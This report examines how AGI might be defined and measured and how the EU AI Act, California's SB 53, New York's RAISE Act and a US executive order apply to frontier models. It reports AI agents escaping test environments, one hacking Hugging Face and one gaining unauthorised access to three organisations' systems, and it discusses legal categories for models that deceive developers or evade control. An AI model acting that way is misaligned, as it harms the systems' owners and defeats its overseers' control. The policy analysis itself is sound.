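Both scores are legitimate. The standard setup compares models on equal terms, while the adapted one comes closer to showing what a model can do with software built to suit it. A law with an 80 percent threshold would have covered Astra under one setup but not the other. The choice of setup still mattered in November, when the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

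ARC Prize warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. It designed the series to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is only one part of general intelligence. A system could learn to play small games quickly and still forget what it learned within a week.

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with a much wider range of tests that researchers have proposed. These are some of the older ones.

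| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing test) | Converse so well that a judge takes it for a person |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers cannot explain from its design |
| Coffee Test | Enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee |
| Robot Student Test | Take university classes and earn a degree |
| Employment Test | Do the jobs that people do for a living |

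The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the first two tests, and it notes that several other proposed aspects of general intelligence had not been tested directly on Astra. The coffee test needs a robot as well as a model, so whether Astra should have to pass it depends on whether AGI includes physical work. The AGI Society also includes ten tasks devised by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would consider success at eight of them strong evidence of generality.

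OpenAI's own results for Astra were uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The mathematics score alone would suggest that Astra is far more capable than almost any human, but the other two suggest that it would need supervision in an office.

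OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of Brockman's statement. A stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, but the timing meant readers could easily have counted it as evidence for Astra. The AGI Society rightly separates what OpenAI's systems can do together from what Astra can do. The distinction also matters to a regulator, because an assessment of the released model would have missed the stronger one.

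The employment test is closest to OpenAI's charter definition, and Epoch AI ran a small test like it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

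Epoch AI is one small employer with demanding research jobs, and two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. The results therefore don't show that the models would fail at most jobs. But the charter defines AGI as systems that *outperform* people at most economically valuable work, and these models did not even match Epoch AI's staff.

Other researchers disagree more about the standard for AGI than about the evidence. A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that human-level intelligence was already here, seven months before Brockman said so. Agüera y Arcas places its arrival even earlier, telling Musser in an interview for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that language is a special task because a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word, and people can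 then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In his view, Astra improved the performance of a kind of system that was already general.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, but would learn from less than a person reads and reason better. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and still lacked a creative spark.

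Hendrycks and colleagues and OpenAI's charter define AGI by what a system can do, while Bach's standard concerns how it learns. A model that matched people at every task after reading the whole internet would meet both definitions but fail Bach's standard. Goertzel's remark also sets a high bar, since a system that can do everything a leading AI researcher can, only faster, would already meet most definitions of AGI. But he was describing his own use of Astra rather than testing it on the full range of human work.

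### The distance from GPT-4

The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-6 Astra scored 169, against 126 for GPT-4. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 43-point gap equals about three years of progress.

Models with similar scores on the index can still differ in ways that matter at work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index but 17 percentage points apart on Epoch AI's own tasks.

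METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it had skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. It then tried the same tasks with AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, which METR calls the model's time horizon, the chance is exactly one half. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

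METR put GPT-4's time horizon at about 5 minutes and GPT-5's at 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is a 27-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every six months. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The time horizon is limited evidence of AGI. Most of METR's tasks have results that a computer can check, unlike writing a report for a client. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker, and it is much shorter at higher rates. It shows a large improvement in one kind of work, and GPT-4's very short horizon supports the view that the model was nowhere near "highly autonomous" in the sense of OpenAI's contract.

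### When the company decides whether the rule applies

The contract is an imperfect guide to how a law on AGI would work, because the incentives would be reversed. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, since a declaration would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. If a law imposed safety tests on AGI and let companies decide for themselves whether they had built it, they would have a reason to wait as long as possible before declaring it.

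A vague definition would make that easy. After 3 September, OpenAI could have told investors that the AGI era had begun and told a regulator that Astra was not AGI. It could have supported the second claim with ARC Prize's warning, Astra's score on AutomationBench and Altman's remark that the term was irrelevant. Without an agreed test, the regulator would have had trouble proving the company wrong. Brockman could speak freely partly because the contract clause was no longer in force. If it had been, the same words might have started a dispute over exclusivity and revenue.

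An outside panel would solve only part of this problem. The 2025 panel was to act after OpenAI declared AGI, so a similar panel under a safety law might never act if a company chose not to make a declaration. The panel would need the power to open an inquiry itself. It would also need access to unreleased models, as the proposed Navier–Stokes proof shows, and a test settled before anyone knew which model would take it.

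Self-assessment can still work where outsiders can check the facts. Many people calculate their own income tax, and most do so honestly because the tax office can inspect their records and fine them. Similarly, a developer can calculate a model's training compute, and an inspector can check the figure against the chips used and the length of the training run. But an inspector who disagreed with a company about whether Astra "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" would have no comparable record to check.

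Other contracts handle uncertain events by choosing a trigger that both sides can observe. The Daily Star draws a comparison with catastrophe bonds and biotech mergers. A catastrophe bond might pay an insurer when an earthquake reaches a stated magnitude, as measured by a named scientific agency. The bond sometimes pays too much or too little because magnitude is an imperfect measure of damage, but the parties know whether it has to pay. A biotech merger might make part of the price depend on whether a regulator approves a drug. In both cases, someone other than the party who benefits determines whether the trigger has been met.

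OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is a more useful model for a safety law than its AGI clause. The threshold describes a particular dangerous ability, and OpenAI used it to delay and restrict a product it wanted to sell, which shows that a company will sometimes apply a rule against its own commercial interest. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and can change it. A law that adopted a similar threshold would at least have to prevent the company from changing it and let someone else check the company's judgement.

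Lawmakers also could not solve the problem by replacing AGI with fixed dates, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. The two companies could do this because the clause divided money and rights between them, and both agreed to the new division. A law on dangerous AI would protect people outside the company, who could not tell from a fixed date whether the company's next model was safe.

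## The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not mention artificial general intelligence. It regulates general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, and an AGI on sale in the EU would be subject to both sets of rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act also applies before a system goes on sale, while a company is testing it or using it only internally. The outcome of the first attempt to enforce the rules on the most capable models depends on that question.

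### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and had no rules for language models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly note on the Act, links the later addition of such rules to the rapid spread of generative AI.

The member states agreed on provisions for general-purpose AI systems in December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on "foundation models", meaning large models that other companies build on, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the result as a separate framework for general-purpose models inside a law based on product safety rules. Those rules generally apply once someone puts a product on the market, so the Act is hard to apply to an AGI that nobody has sold.

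Some early commentators on the drafts wrote "AGI" where the drafts had "general-purpose AI". Readers could have thought the EU was already debating rules for human-level machines, when the drafts were about models like GPT-4.

### Which models count as general-purpose

Under the official definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into other software. AlphaFold would not qualify because it does one kind of task, but an AGI easily would.

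The Act's lower limit for general-purpose AI models is vague. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) asked whether the Act covered GPT-3, or even GPT-2. The European Commission gave a rough answer in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. According to its summary, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

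A common shortcut for estimating a language model's training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens the model trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. That puts it just above the threshold, while GPT-2, which took far less computing, is below it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers may use any method that is accurate to within 30 percent. They can work from the model's design, as here, or from records of their chip usage.

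### The class with systemic risk

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, 100 times the guideline figure for general-purpose models.

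The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

The Act compares each model with the best models of its time, so the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve. An AGI would meet this standard unless other systems were already well beyond AGI. Compute is an imperfect measure of ability, so it matters that an AGI trained with little compute would still meet the standard.

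Caputo doubts that the broader test will have much effect in practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has limited staff, and a numerical threshold gives it a definite answer. He also thinks officials would have to stretch the phrase about total training compute to cover models that gain much of their ability by reasoning at length when they answer. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but it was still 10²⁵ in the text in force on 27 July 2026.

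The Commission can also put a model in the class by its own decision. The Act's criteria for this include the size of the model and its training data, the number of users, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The preamble, excerpted in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of these articles, adds a model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use. The full list also includes how well a model can learn new, distinct tasks, which is the closest the Act comes to describing AGI.

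The Commission can act without waiting for a developer to declare anything, unlike the expert panel in OpenAI's contract. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission to a model that the developer has not reported.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, they must also:

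- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties are broad enough that a developer could read "assess and reduce" as requiring very little. The EU therefore had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits them to using at least the state of the art in many of their safety measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

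CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories to the Code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code connects it with deception, resistance to having its goals changed, and self-replication, among other things. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

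Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and, if not, take further measures until the risk is acceptable. They promise to continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. This largely addresses Ide-Kostic's 2023 complaint that the draft ignored alignment. The Act's preamble also mentions control problems "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

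The word "acceptable" is the weak point, because each developer proposes its own criteria for it. OpenAI has the same freedom under its preparedness framework, but the Code requires it to explain its criteria to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

### GPT-4 as a worked example

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 210 times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model and 2.1 times the threshold for systemic risk. The estimate is imprecise, but GPT-4 would fall below the threshold only if the estimate were more than double the true figure. Caputo also classifies GPT-4 as a model with systemic risk.

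OpenAI could have tried to rebut the presumption by arguing that GPT-4 no longer had high-impact capabilities. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in the world in 2023, but by 2026 it was far behind the leading models.

GPT-4 never needed to comply with the Act's duties, because they apply to older models only after a delay. Under the transition rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last standard version of GPT-4, more than nine months before that deadline. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff, so it does not qualify for the extra time.

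GPT-6.2 Astra is an easier case, because it is one of the strongest models available and came out after the cut-off.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it in the class with systemic risk? | Presumed, from estimated compute | Yes, as one of the most advanced models |
| When must its developer comply? | By 2 August 2027 | From its release in the EU |
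| Was it still in use in late 2026? | No, OpenAI had retired it | Yes |

This conclusion doesn't depend on how much computing OpenAI used for Astra, because much weaker models were already in the class in 2025. In a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example. OpenAI also has the same duties whether or not Greg Brockman was right that AGI had arrived.

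### The dates that changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which the Council approved on 29 June. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many of these had been due to start in August 2026. The amendment did not change the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models.

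The delay also postpones the requirement that people be able to stop high-risk systems, a control that Doker doubted would work on an AGI. Even after the delay, a system built on an AGI would count as high-risk only if someone used it in a listed area, such as education or the courts, or in a regulated product. An AGI that ran a company's accounts might never qualify. The AGI's developer would still have to follow the rules for general-purpose models.

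### Military systems

Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. The exemption applies whether a government or a private company runs the system. According to *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems are exempt because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and international law governs military conduct. The Act would therefore not cover an AGI that a defence ministry commissioned for its own use, however dangerous it was.

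The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public still owes the usual duties for the public version. If a police force used a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would cover that use too. Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers. The exemption also refers only to AI systems, so one could argue that a general-purpose model inside a military system is still subject to the rules for models. That argument is weak if the developer supplies the model only to the military, since the EU treaties would still reserve national security to the member states.

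Today's leading models are commercial products, so the exemption does not put them outside the Act. The exemption would matter much more if a government built an AGI in secret, and the EU could not easily extend the Act to that case without changing its treaties.

### Research and testing before release

The Act exempts research in three places. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that developers make and use solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

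Read literally, these provisions would let a company train an AGI and experiment on it for years without any duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page supports this reading because it says research, development and prototyping before release are outside the rules.

Other parts of the law, however, suggest that its duties begin before release. Developers must assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and an assessment that started on launch day would often be too late. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and under the Code, signatories should assess risks throughout that life. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before release, as soon as a developer knows that a model will meet the condition for the systemic-risk class.

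One can reconcile these provisions by applying the duties, even before sale, to any model that the developer later sells. A developer that planned to release an AGI would then have to assess its risks during training. But a developer that never meant to release it could still claim the exemption, and officials would have trouble proving the developer's intentions.

The exemption for scientific research may be narrower than it looks. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research argues that it does not cover research aimed at products. Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product research from the EU's law on chemicals, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes work such as scaling up production in a factory.

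By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that a company used to improve its next commercial model. Pistillo acknowledges problems with the comparison. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at the CERN particle accelerator, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A discovery about how models learn can also be good science and end up in a product a year later.

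### Internal use

A company with an AGI might keep it for its own research. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. More recently, OpenAI used a model stronger than Astra, its released model, for its proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

The argument that the Act covers internal use has several steps:

1. The Act applies to a developer that puts an AI system into service, and the definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
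2. To do useful work for employees, a model needs other software around it, such as access to files and computers. The model and this software together form an AI system.
3. According to Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. The developer therefore owes the duties for general-purpose models, even if no customer ever uses the model.

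The opposing argument is that Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the EU market, and a company that uses its own model has not supplied it to anyone. Courts use recitals, which are part of the preamble, to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Recital 97 also contains an exception for models used in purely internal processes, provided that they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that designs the company's next product might well be essential, but the recital does not address that case.

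Location is another obstacle. If OpenAI used a model only in California, that would not be "own use in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if employees in Europe used the system, or if someone used its output in the EU. The second condition could be very broad, since it might cover an internal model in California that wrote part of the code for a product Europeans use. But a company could avoid the first condition by blocking its European offices from the model, and it would surely contest the second in court.

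Pistillo thinks the Act is better read as covering most internal use, though he calls the question open. His reading fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules, because a company's most capable model is often unreleased. But it depends on several disputable steps, whereas California's law on frontier models refers to internal use directly.

### No ban on developing AGI

Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring and some harmful forms of manipulation, but no article bans building an AGI or requires a licence to do so.

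The Act allows the Commission to stop a particular model. It can order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market, though withdrawal does not delete the model from the developer's computers. A developer that has signed the Code has also promised not to continue with a model whose risks are unacceptable. These measures depend on evidence about the particular model. People who think that some AGIs could be safe may prefer this to a ban, while those who think any AGI would be too dangerous will find it inadequate.

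### Systems that act on their own

Gardhouse and colleagues worry instead that the Act treats AI as having fixed limits and stable risks once it is in use. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at The Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

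A good result in one office was therefore poor evidence of how the system would behave in another. An AGI that kept learning would make the problem worse, because its developer would have tested an earlier version. The Code partly addresses this by requiring assessment throughout a model's life. But Gardhouse and colleagues say that good oversight of such systems needs technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide.

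### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It first used these powers in August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said it had asked leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright. In an October speech, she said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

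The question followed two incidents that became public that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. During a test at Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

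Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

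Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Whether Article 2(8) exempts the tests depends largely on whether the models had already been released. It protects testing only before a model goes on the market or into service, so it would not help a company that was testing a model already on sale. If the models were unreleased, the Commission could cite the article's last sentence, which says the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents acted on real systems, but the Act defines real-world testing as testing a company does to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company meant its agent to leave the test environment.

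The Commission could also argue from the chemicals law. If research gets lighter rules because it happens under controlled conditions, a developer that loses control of its experiment has a weak claim to those rules. This is a sensible reason for a narrow exemption, but Article 2(8) does not mention controlled conditions, and a court might refuse to add that requirement.

The Commission is also preparing to examine models more closely. Its scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, and its *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Such evaluations would be most useful before release, when the developer can still change its plans. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, the Commission may have no power to require them then. It can change the compute threshold by itself, but only the EU's legislators can narrow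 the exemption.

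## United States rules for the most capable models

The United States has no federal statute that regulates the developers of the most capable AI models. California and New York have passed their own laws. The federal government has relied on executive orders, existing export controls and a voluntary accord with company heads. In 2025 Congress passed a law that mentions "artificial general intelligence", but only as a subject for a Pentagon committee to study.

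### Two state laws with the same definitions

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first law on frontier AI safety. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

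New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed changes she had negotiated with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the changes replaced much of the act with wording close to California's. The original version would have covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

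Both laws apply to a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An AGI would easily fit that description.

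Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies face the laws' main fines. A well-funded laboratory that built toward AGI without selling anything would have to report serious incidents, but neither state could fine it under those provisions for failing to do so.

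Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
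- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition includes evading control, the laws address the kind of harm that Ide-Kostic and Doker associated with AGI without defining AGI. It excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

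The table compares the main provisions, using AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million a year | Same |
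| Catastrophic risk includes evading control | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
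| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### What developers must do

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework includes the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

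When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

Neither state sets a maximum level of risk. Developers choose their own thresholds, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice. But the states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. This might also tempt companies to promise less. Unlike California's act, New York's requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which gives them slightly less room to be vague.

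The fines are small for companies of this size. For a company that just met the revenue test, $1 million would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $15 million for the same company, and the gap widens as revenue grows. Fines for multiple violations can add up, though, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would bring bad publicity.

New York's registration rule looks more like a licence, although the new oversight office does not have to approve the model. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's running costs. A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Neither state's law gives officials the power to stop a release because a model is too dangerous.

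### Why GPT-4 falls below the threshold

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As a share of the state threshold, that is

(2.1 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁶ = 0.21.

GPT-4's training therefore used about a fifth of the computing needed. Either law would cover the model only if the true figure were nearly five times the estimate. Fine-tuning could hardly have closed the gap, because it would have had to use another 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times as much as the original training.

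In the EU, by contrast, GPT-4 is presumed to be a model with systemic risk, because the threshold there is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. The thresholds differ partly because legislators chose them at different times. The EU settled its rules in December 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best models. California's legislature acted in 2025, after the first model had passed 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate, and wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

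The European Commission can add a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to its strictest class if the model is capable enough, but the California and New York laws give regulators no similar power. The developer of an AGI trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to follow the EU's rules for the most advanced models, but not California's or New York's. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier could one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

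SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are sensible criteria for any trigger, and a definition based on matching human intelligence would do badly on all of them. The department can only recommend changes, and legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer.

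Judging by Epoch AI's trend, the strongest models of late 2026 are almost certainly above the threshold. But companies seldom publish their training compute, so the public must rely on estimates.

One part of SB 53 could have applied to GPT-4. The whistleblower chapter covers only frontier developers, but it defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size. If OpenAI had trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, making it a frontier developer, it could not lawfully have punished a safety employee for reporting a catastrophic danger from GPT-4. This protection would have been in force during the last ten months that GPT-4 was available to developers.

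### Models that stay inside the company, and models that escape

SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models, while the EU Act leaves open whether such use is covered. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also review its safety measures before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state summaries of any assessment of these risks. New York's act imposes the same duties. These duties would apply to the unreleased model behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof if OpenAI trained it with enough computing power, whereas Pistillo's argument that the EU Act covers internal use depends on a chain of disputed steps.

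The public would learn little from this, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and the summaries of internal risk are confidential. A company that built an AGI and kept it in-house could therefore comply without announcing that it existed, although it would have to tell the state about any catastrophic risk it had assessed.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than the definition of catastrophic risk suggests. A company must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

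1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

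In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have died, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the escape only if the agent had deceived the company in the way the fourth item describes. An agent that found a hole in its test environment and went through it might not meet that condition. The law requires companies to assess the risk that a model will evade control, but it does not require them to report many of the near misses that would show the state whether those assessments were right.

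### Early access for the federal government

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. An executive order cannot create new duties for private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries that the order would make American companies less competitive. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, and the final order allows up to 30 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider leaving time for the review in their release schedules. It also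 says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

The order covers models based on their ability in cybersecurity. Under the plan, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, tests models against a classified benchmark and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train their models for it, but also leaves developers unsure which models will be covered. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, participants can therefore ask whether a model they are still developing is likely to qualify.

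Nobody outside the government can check whether GPT-4 would have qualified under the order, but its poor results on hard programming problems suggest it almost certainly would not have. GPT-6 Astra is much more likely to qualify, because OpenAI placed it at the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. The order would fail to cover an AGI only if the system were poor at breaking into computers, which is hard to imagine if it matched people at most mental work.

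The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasises that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permit for AI models. Heise online was sceptical and called the companies "voluntold". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) agrees with the White House that the order is voluntary in form, but calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

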